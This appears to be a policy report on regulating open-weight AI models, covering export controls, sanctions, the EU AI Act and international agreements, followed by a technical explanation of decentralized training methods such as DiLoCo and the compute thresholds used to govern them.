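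The standard for passing matters as much as the tests. OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with models that were already available. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can already get an equivalent. But the standard loosens over many releases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each one passed.

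A law could avoid this by setting a fixed limit. For example, it could ban publication of any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen, including models that do so only once their safeguards are removed. Below that limit, the amount of testing a release needs could depend on how the model compares with existing ones. This rule seems better suited to open weights than the other three because it blocks few harmless models and doesn't allow the release of a dangerous one just because a deadline has passed. It would need tests that can detect the danger, and a regulator should run them on the exact file that the publisher intends to upload.

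## Can a regime reach publishers in other countries?

A government can't stop a foreign lab from publishing a model, but it can make the lab's next model harder to train and keep its models out of public agencies and big companies. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls, removed DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies and threatened Moonshot with sanctions. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro on the dates it had promised. The European Union claims authority over any model on its market, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

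| Lever | Who has to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Companies that sell chips or rent them out abroad | Tightened in November |
| Blacklist or sanctions | The lab's American suppliers, investors and customers | Threatened against Moonshot, on hold for DeepSeek |
| Ban on use | Government agencies or businesses | In force for DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies |
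| Duties on hosts and clouds | Hugging Face, Amazon and similar companies | Largely untried |
| Action against copying | The lab, or the closed developer it copies | Accusations and technical defenses |
| EU AI Act | The publisher | Enforceable since August |

### Chips

Chip controls take effect before a model exists. A lab that can't get enough advanced chips has to train a smaller model, take longer or use worse hardware. For years the biggest loophole was renting chips abroad. American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but a Chinese company could still use them remotely in a data center elsewhere in Asia.

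*US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how such a deal worked. In June 2024 Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, paid Megaspeed, a local data center company, up to $474 million in advance. Megaspeed started importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit on computing power that Alibaba would rent.

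The Commerce Department acted against such arrangements twice in November 2026. On November 16 it restricted the sale of American AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and required licenses for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A week later it added Apex, three Megaspeed companies and three others to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations that American suppliers need a license to sell controlled technology to. Commerce will refuse those licenses by default. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing.

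The Entity List covers only the companies Commerce names. A 2025 rule would have extended it automatically to companies that a listed firm mostly owns, but the United States suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs that suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that Commerce hasn't noticed.

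Zhipu is the best test of how much these measures achieve, because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, its GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to get competitive results near the frontier without any Nvidia hardware in training. That is one newsletter's account, and it may understate how much foreign chips helped Zhipu. But the blacklisting didn't put Zhipu out of business. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that a later version, GLM-5.2, led the open-weight models on one independent index through June 2026.

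The controls may still have an effect, since nobody knows what Zhipu would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. The White House also alleges that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. If that is true, the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot, but it also means a leading Chinese lab still wanted American chips enough to seek them out abroad. Chip controls probably slow Chinese publishers down, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

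### Blacklists and sanctions

Putting Moonshot itself on the Entity List would mainly limit what other companies could send it and wouldn't limit what it could upload. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. These include a lab's supply of chips but not its internet connection.

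The administration has also hesitated to use the list. In 2025, a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the White House held off to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On July 22, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting were "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole American AI. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights five days later. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight lab over copying.

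Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a lab. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, none of which publishes a frontier model: a startup founded by a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, an investment firm and three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

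The effect of sanctioning a publisher would depend partly on the license for its model. Kimi K3's license requires companies with high revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model. If sanctions prohibited that agreement, big American cloud companies would have no legal way to offer K3. GLM-5's permissive license lets anyone use the model without contacting Zhipu, so there would be no agreement to prohibit.

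Sanctions may also be unable to stop downloads. The main American sanctions statute doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials", even from an enemy country. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. No court has decided whether weights qualify. If they do, the president could use that statute to stop Americans from paying Moonshot but not from downloading its weights.

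### Bans on use

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in July 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but disclosed the order only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Because DeepSeek's weights are open, a supplier can build one of its models into its own software under another name. Agencies will have to ask suppliers where their models came from, and may find the answers hard to check.

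Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Nearly 200 startups asked the administration in July to keep Chinese open-weight models legal, arguing that a ban would raise their costs. The closest precedent for a wider ban is from 2024, when Commerce prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Existing users could keep using the software, but it soon lost its value without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its publisher.

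The usual reason for such bans, data security, is also weaker for weights than for apps. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in 2025 because of worries about data collection and leaks. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to the company, but an agency that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send anything to China. A ban on the weights needs another justification, such as hidden flaws or dangerous abilities in the model.

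### Hosts and clouds

A more even-handed approach would be to regulate the domestic companies that distribute and run models. For example, a law could bar cloud companies from offering any model above a certain size, regardless of who made it, until a government body had tested it. Like any control on cloud companies, this would miss models small enough to run on a laptop.

Such a rule would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss as discrimination. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that, after the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". That complaint would be weaker against a test that Amazon's Ergo also has to pass.

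Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A developer in Beijing can ignore such a duty, so the law would need to hold American cloud companies, which have to comply, responsible when the developer is out of reach. A cloud company could check how the model behaves, but it would know little about how the developer trained it.

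### Copying through a model's answers

A lab can improve its model by training it on the answers of a stronger one. On the day of Bessent's threat, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this covertly, on an industrial scale, with Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had already denied copying and credited K3's progress to its own design. Several researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to do this between Fable's release and K3's completion. Fable was also offline from June 12 until July 1, for reasons explained below, and K3 launched on July 16.

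Closed developers can defend themselves against copying without waiting for a court. In October Anthropic reported new attempts at large-scale copying. It stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, a feature copiers could use to extract the model's reasoning, according to Zhou. But a developer has to show its model's answers to paying customers, and some customers will be copiers using false names.

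A ban on the technique would be hard to write because developers constantly use it on their own models, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. In July, 77 companies and organizations asked for narrow rules against unlawful copying instead of broad limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted action against industrial-scale copying, tighter chip controls, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If copying explains only part of the Chinese labs' progress, stopping it would delay their releases but not end them.

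### Europe's claim over foreign publishers

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market, so the Chinese company Moonshot has the same obligations to the Commission as the French company Mistral. A publisher based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there if its model poses systemic risk, even if the license is fully open.

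Collecting a fine from a lab that only uploads files is harder. Italy faced a similar problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its app. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights.

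A publisher might try to escape the Act with a license that excludes Europeans, as Meta did with some Llama models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market then becomes the model's provider. This puts the duties on a company the Commission can find, but they could be a heavy burden, because a small software firm in Lyon can't easily document a training run in Beijing. Most such firms would presumably choose another model, which would keep the excluded one out of European products, though Europeans could still run it on their own computers.

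### How American export law treats weights

American export rules generally don't cover technology or software that its owner has published, which means made available for anyone to get and pass on. This exclusion applies to textbooks, open-source software and model weights. Weights released under a license that limits redistribution might not qualify.

The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it first put model weights under export control in January 2025. Its rule required a license to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open development outside the controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and its policy has been not to enforce it.

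A year later the same administration used export law far more aggressively. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials had heard that a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone.

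Commerce regularly sends chip companies letters like this about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power. Harvard Law Review likewise reads recent regulations as suggesting that letting a foreigner use Fable doesn't "release" it.

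These doubts didn't matter much in practice, because Anthropic obeyed at once. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the controls entirely, after what he described as a new evaluation of the diversion risks (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on July 1. A Commerce official later told Congress that the order hadn't gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The DeepSeek listing had passed interagency review but was still on hold.

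One letter took a closed American model away from every user in the world, while the threat of sanctions had no visible effect on the release of Kimi K3. The difference is partly due to the developers' nationality, but it also matters whether the weights are published. Suppose Lutnick had sent the same letter to Amazon on December 2, the day after it released Ergo. Amazon could have closed its service and deleted its download page, but people abroad would already have had copies, and the export rules probably would not have covered the published file.

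The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion. In 2020 it kept certain files for 3D-printing guns under export control even when someone posts them online, and it could try the same with the weights of dangerous models. An American publisher would then need permission before uploading, which would raise the same free-speech problems as a license. The change would have little effect on Moonshot, which uploads from China.

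Export law creates awkward incentives for a safety regime. A developer that keeps its model closed can fix or withdraw it, so the government can shut the model down with a letter. Once a developer publishes its model, it loses that control but also escapes most of its exposure to export law.

### China's rules and its labs' choices

Only Beijing can order Moonshot not to publish. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion have to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, which largely covers politically forbidden content. The rules exempt developers that don't offer their technology to the Chinese public, so a model meant only for foreigners doesn't need approval. But the big labs serve both Chinese and foreign users, so they have to satisfy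 China's censors.

China could restrict publication quickly. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export license, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, and it could add frontier weights to that list. So far official policy has encouraged open-source AI. The safety measures Chinese labs have taken before releases, such as Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's removal of hacking material, were voluntary.

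Some labs may stop publishing their best models for their own reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November. The likely motive is money, since a company with a cloud business earns more from a model that customers can't run elsewhere. It's too early to call this a trend, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month.

If Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights, foreign regulators would have an easier job, because they can block a service or remove an app. But a regime can't count on every lab stopping, and one that kept publishing would be enough to keep frontier weights in circulation.

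### What an international agreement would need

An agreement on open-weight release rules could begin with very few members. Nearly all the publishers near the frontier today, including Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, are in the United States, China or France, so an agreement among those three governments and the EU would cover them. Without China, it would not cover the strongest open-weight models.

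The members would first have to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and on testing for them with the safeguards removed. They would also need a waiting period before release. British and American testers got useful results on Kimi K3 in eleven days, so a month's notice might be enough if the publisher had to withhold the weights until testing ended. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give its unreleased models to the other's intelligence agencies, so governments would also have to trust each other's results. Each country could test its own models using shared methods, with a few foreign observers.

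Forbidden releases would be easy to detect because they are public and anyone can test the file. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder to check, since capping training requires inspectors to find hidden data centers. But nobody can undo a release, and a government could arrange a leak and blame thieves. Members would therefore need penalties that deter publishers, such as losing access to foreign clouds and customers, and an agreement to keep untested weights off their hosting sites.

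China would presumably want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. Washington has held back export measures for diplomatic reasons before, as it did with DeepSeek and the rule on subsidiaries. The two governments also have an AI dialogue, and when China's commerce ministry attacked the DeepSeek order, it urged Washington to use that dialogue. Neither government has publicly offered a deal on open weights.

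The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security falls well short of this, because a publisher could sign it and still release any model it liked. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States and China didn't. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk.

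Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said on November 30 that the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the right members, since the United States, China, France and the EU all belong. Independent checks could become the basis for testing models before publication, but the announced aims don't include a power to stop a release.

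## How does training over the internet work, and how far can it scale?

Computers scattered across the internet can train a language model together if each one trains its own copy alone for a while and then sends the others a compressed record of how the weights changed. The largest finished run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and produced a model roughly as good as one Meta released in 2023. Much larger runs look technically possible, but getting people to contribute enough chips is harder. Decentralized training probably fell further behind the frontier in 2026.

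### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers train a model in steps. At each step the model predicts a batch of text, and the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. To go faster, developers run many copies of the model at once and give each copy a different part of the batch. After every step the machines average their gradients, so all the copies make the same adjustment and stay identical.

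A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. For a model with 10 billion weights, at 32 bits per number, the gradient is 40 gigabytes. Machines in a data center exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), so they can share a gradient in a second or so. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps) would need an hour and a half, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The research group Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

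The machines also have to wait for each other at every step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, even though it controlled the hardware. A network of volunteers has the added problem that people can switch off their computers whenever they like.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Most of the recent projects build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round works like this:

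1. Every site starts with the same shared model, whose weights are θ_old, and its own portion of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps. Site number i ends up with weights θ_i.
3. Each site sends out the change in its weights, θ_old − θ_i, and the system averages the changes from all k sites:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_k)]

4. An "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result. In its simplest form, with a step size α, the update is

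θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 on two sites and ends at 0.44 on one and 0.48 on the other, so the average change Δ is 0.04. With α = 1, the new value is 0.46, the average of the two. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds will fall a bit further. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and got the best results with this one.

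In the main experiment, eight sites communicated every 500 steps (H = 500), 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The resulting model was slightly better at predicting text than one trained the ordinary way with the same data and computing. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made predictions only 2.9% worse by the usual measure. But the models were tiny, with at most 400 million weights.

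### How much time goes into communication

One example is a model with 10 billion weights, trained at sites that exchange 8-bit updates every 100 steps over 100 Mbps links. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect organized in 2024, was the same size and exchanged updates at the same precision and interval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1's sites, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, needed about 38 minutes for 100 steps.

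Each update contains 10^10 × 8 bits, or 80 gigabits. The usual way of averaging makes every site send about twice that much, once to combine the changes and once to pass on the result. At 100 Mbps the exchange takes

2 × 80,000 megabits ÷ 100 Mbps = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The sites therefore spend 27 of every 65 minutes communicating, or 41% of the time. The choice of H makes a big difference:

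| Steps between exchanges (H) | Computing time | Communication time | Share spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 27 minutes | 99% |
| 100 | 38 minutes | 27 minutes | 41% |
| 500 | 190 minutes | 27 minutes | 12% |

INTELLECT-1 did better than the middle row because its links were faster. Its exchanges took 8.3 minutes on average, about 18% of the total time.

More powerful sites need faster links because they finish their 100 steps sooner but still have as much to send. With ten times as many chips per site, the share in the middle row would rise from 41% to about 88%. Charles, Teston and colleagues simulated training a 10-billion-weight model on sites that take 0.8 seconds per step in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Even with H = 100, keeping the chips busy half the time required 1.4 gigabits per second (Gbps). A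 company linking its own data centers can easily pay for that, but few homes have such a connection.

### Sending less and waiting less

Sites can shrink their updates by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B did both. Out of every 4,096 changes, each site sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That comes to

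64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight,

or 146 times less than sending every change at 32 bits. A full update for its 72 billion weights would have been 288 gigabytes, and the compressed one was about 2. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that kept recurring got through eventually.

Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained independently for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in 70 seconds. They give the link speeds as at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. But each site downloaded updates from up to 20 sites, about 39 gigabytes, which would take over ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The real connections were probably around eight times faster (the reported figures may be in megabytes per second rather than megabits, or may be for each of a site's eight chips). So the run shows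 that training works over the public internet, but not that it works over a household connection.

Sites can also compute while they communicate. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. A site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and merges the result a few steps late. In the 100-step example above, the 27 minutes of communication could in principle take place entirely during the 38 minutes of computing. Epoch AI says that this method, combined with 4-bit updates, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. A newer variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, reduces the waiting further by requiring the copies of the model to match only approximately. Its tests used models with up to about a billion weights.

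### Splitting the model's layers among machines

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Anyone was allowed to join Covenant-72B, but few people could afford to, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent (Cruz, *Orion-100B*).

Alternatively, each machine can hold a few of the model's layers. Text then passes through the machines in order, and corrections pass back in reverse. The startup Pluralis Research trained its Pluralis-8B model this way in 2026, on graphics cards with as little as 24 gigabytes of memory.

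These machines have to communicate constantly, because each one needs the previous one's output. In Pluralis-8B that output was 4,096 × 5,120 numbers for each passage of text, or 671 megabits. Sending it over a 200 Mbps link would take more than three seconds, while a typical machine in the middle of the chain took about 0.3 seconds to do its own calculations. Pluralis designed the layers so that the part of their output that varies between passages can be described with a hundredth as many numbers, and the next machine can reconstruct the rest exactly.

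This approach works better as models grow. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the calculations, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point, citing earlier research.

Splitting the layers also means that no contributor has the complete weights. Pluralis could still assemble the whole model, because its own services saved a copy every 500 steps.

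### Reinforcement learning with scattered workers

After the main training stage, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to many problems in mathematics or programming, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the computing, and machines can do it without communicating with each other. Each machine downloads a recent version of the model and sends back its answers as text.

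According to Epoch AI, training still works when the workers' copies of the model are two to five updates behind, so workers can keep producing answers while a new version downloads. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. The company started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and collected answers from more than 800 machines. These machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights.

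This may be the easiest part of training to decentralize, but it needs a good model to start from. Prime Intellect also went back to centralized computers to train the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3.

### What is lost as sites are added

Copies of a model trained separately at different sites drift apart, and averaging their changes discards some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect for up to eight copies by comparing the averaged model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, with that of a model trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data.

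| Weights in the model | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it eventually becomes a small gain. With four copies, though, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion, possibly because the team tuned the settings of its largest models less thoroughly.

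Small differences in loss take a lot of computing to make up. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that a run spread across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one data center (10,000 is about 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). This extrapolation goes far beyond what anyone has tested. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 16 copies of the model to 64 quadrupled the total computing and barely changed the result.

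Splitting a model's layers across machines helps here, because 10,000 machines could share a few dozen copies of the model instead of each training its own. But it also loses some efficiency. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of theoretical chip capacity as a similar model in an ordinary data center.

### The runs so far

The table covers the main runs that trained a new model. Where the developers gave no FLOP figure, the total is an estimate based on six operations per weight per token. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

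| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved sites only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | Not reported |
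| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips, all provisioned for the run | Not reported |

The first two models were weak. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing to train. Nous Research's Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, although it used about five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. The MMLU result comes from the makers of Covenant-72B, who had a stake in the comparison but tested all the published models in the same way.

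Covenant-72B was a big improvement. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%) after training on just over half as much text, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

It was also the first of the large runs that anyone with the right hardware could join without approval. The startup Covenant AI organized it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. To keep out cheats and saboteurs, a checking program tested whether a participant's changes made the model better at predicting text. It also compared the changes' effects on the participant's assigned data and on other data, to catch people who copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and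 the system used those of about 17.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their graphics cards. Training lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many contributors dropped out at once, the model's error rose briefly and then recovered. Avraham and colleagues wanted to show that the system works, so they compared its training loss with that of a data center run, which was slightly lower, instead of testing what the model could do. Pluralis also kept a good deal of control. It decided which machines could join, assigned their layers, and ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which supplied about 30% of the total computing capacity.

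Orion-100B has the most weights but was only a brief test. Macrocosmos, another company on Bittensor, spread the model over 48 single chips in five American data centers and stopped after about two days to save money. Cruz reports that the run reached about 65% of the training speed of an equivalent data center setup. It processed 9,000 tokens per second, and at that rate training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years.

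Covenant AI has since left Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described how those still running Covenant AI's former part of the network planned to train a model with a trillion weights. They do not appear to have produced a finished model by early December.

### Google's version

Google has used the same ideas to link its own data centers. In April 2026 it introduced Decoupled DiLoCo, in which the sites no longer wait for each other. A central program collects model changes from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to changes from sites that have processed more text, and sends back an updated model. If a site fails, the others keep training.

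*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds on average. With eight independent sites, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop broken parts and continue. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion weights, were about as good as those trained the ordinary way. The sites could also use different generations of chips.

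Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which is well within what existing connections between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same distances.

Google owns every machine, so this is distributed training, and Google doesn't have to worry about strangers sabotaging the model. But the paper describes the method in detail, so groups with less money can try it too.

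### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of frontier models, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

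Epoch AI used two comparisons to judge how long such growth could last. The first was Folding@home, a protein simulation project that is the largest ever run on volunteers' computers. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The second was the Bitcoin network, which has around $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI thought decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger.

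Its optimism about the technology has held up well. It suggested that better compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B, which was already in training at the time, is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and performs far better.

The growth hasn't continued, at least in public. By the estimates in the table, Covenant-72B used about 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience. Growth of 20 times would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, and nobody appears to have finished one a tenth that size. If the frontier kept growing 5 times a year, the gap has widened from 1,000 times to about 3,000 times. One year isn't much evidence when there are so few runs, and a single big project could restore the trend. But the growth since 2020 is a poor guide to future growth because it started from almost nothing.

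Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated the network behind Covenant-72B. It put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. In each round of about 21 minutes, though, some 17 sites processed 200 million tokens between them, which works out to

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^6) ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations per second.

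That is about 4,000 times slower than the data center. There were also fewer participants than planned, so the organizers had to extend the training schedule.

Folding@home and Bitcoin show what is possible under unusually good conditions. Folding@home held its peak only briefly, in March 2020. Its volunteers could work on separate simulations, without the constant coordination that training needs. Bitcoin miners get paid in a currency they can sell immediately. Contributors to an AI model need some other source of income, and a model that anyone can download for free doesn't obviously provide one.

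The Bitcoin comparison is less impressive in money than in electricity, the measure some supporters have used. Epoch AI estimates that all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about as much as a single one-gigawatt AI data center. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), by the founder of Pluralis, instead compares Bitcoin's average draw of about 17 gigawatts in 2022 with the quarter of a gigawatt or so that the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to buy in 2024 would use. But AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, and mining machines can't train models.

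There is some evidence that people want to take part. During the Pluralis-8B run, 612 different internet addresses asked to join, and two-thirds never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis, a small startup, didn't test whether it could attract thousands of participants.

Even in the Bitcoin case, decentralized training wouldn't catch up with the frontier. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, it would use up the 5,000-fold room for growth in less than three years, though Epoch AI says three to six. The frontier would grow nearly 100-fold in that time, so the gap would shrink from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold (1,000 × 100 ÷ 5,000), then start widening again.

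Even if a decentralized network never catches up with the frontier, it could still train much more capable models than it does today. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate cited earlier, then in about five years a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now.

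## Can rules based on computing power detect and cover dispersed training?

A rule based on computing power can cover a dispersed training run if it counts all the computing used to train the model, wherever the chips are. The European and American thresholds already work that way. Finding a run that nobody has reported is much harder, because governments rely on developers' own figures and have few ways to check them. So far, even the largest known decentralized run has used only about a twentieth of the computing that triggers Europe's heaviest duties.

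### Why regulators chose computing power

Chips can't be copied, unlike training data and methods, which people can copy without leaving much trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three advantages for a regulator: large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny people chips through export controls or licensing, and computing operations can be counted. Chip manufacturing is also concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories in the world able to make advanced chips in 2023.

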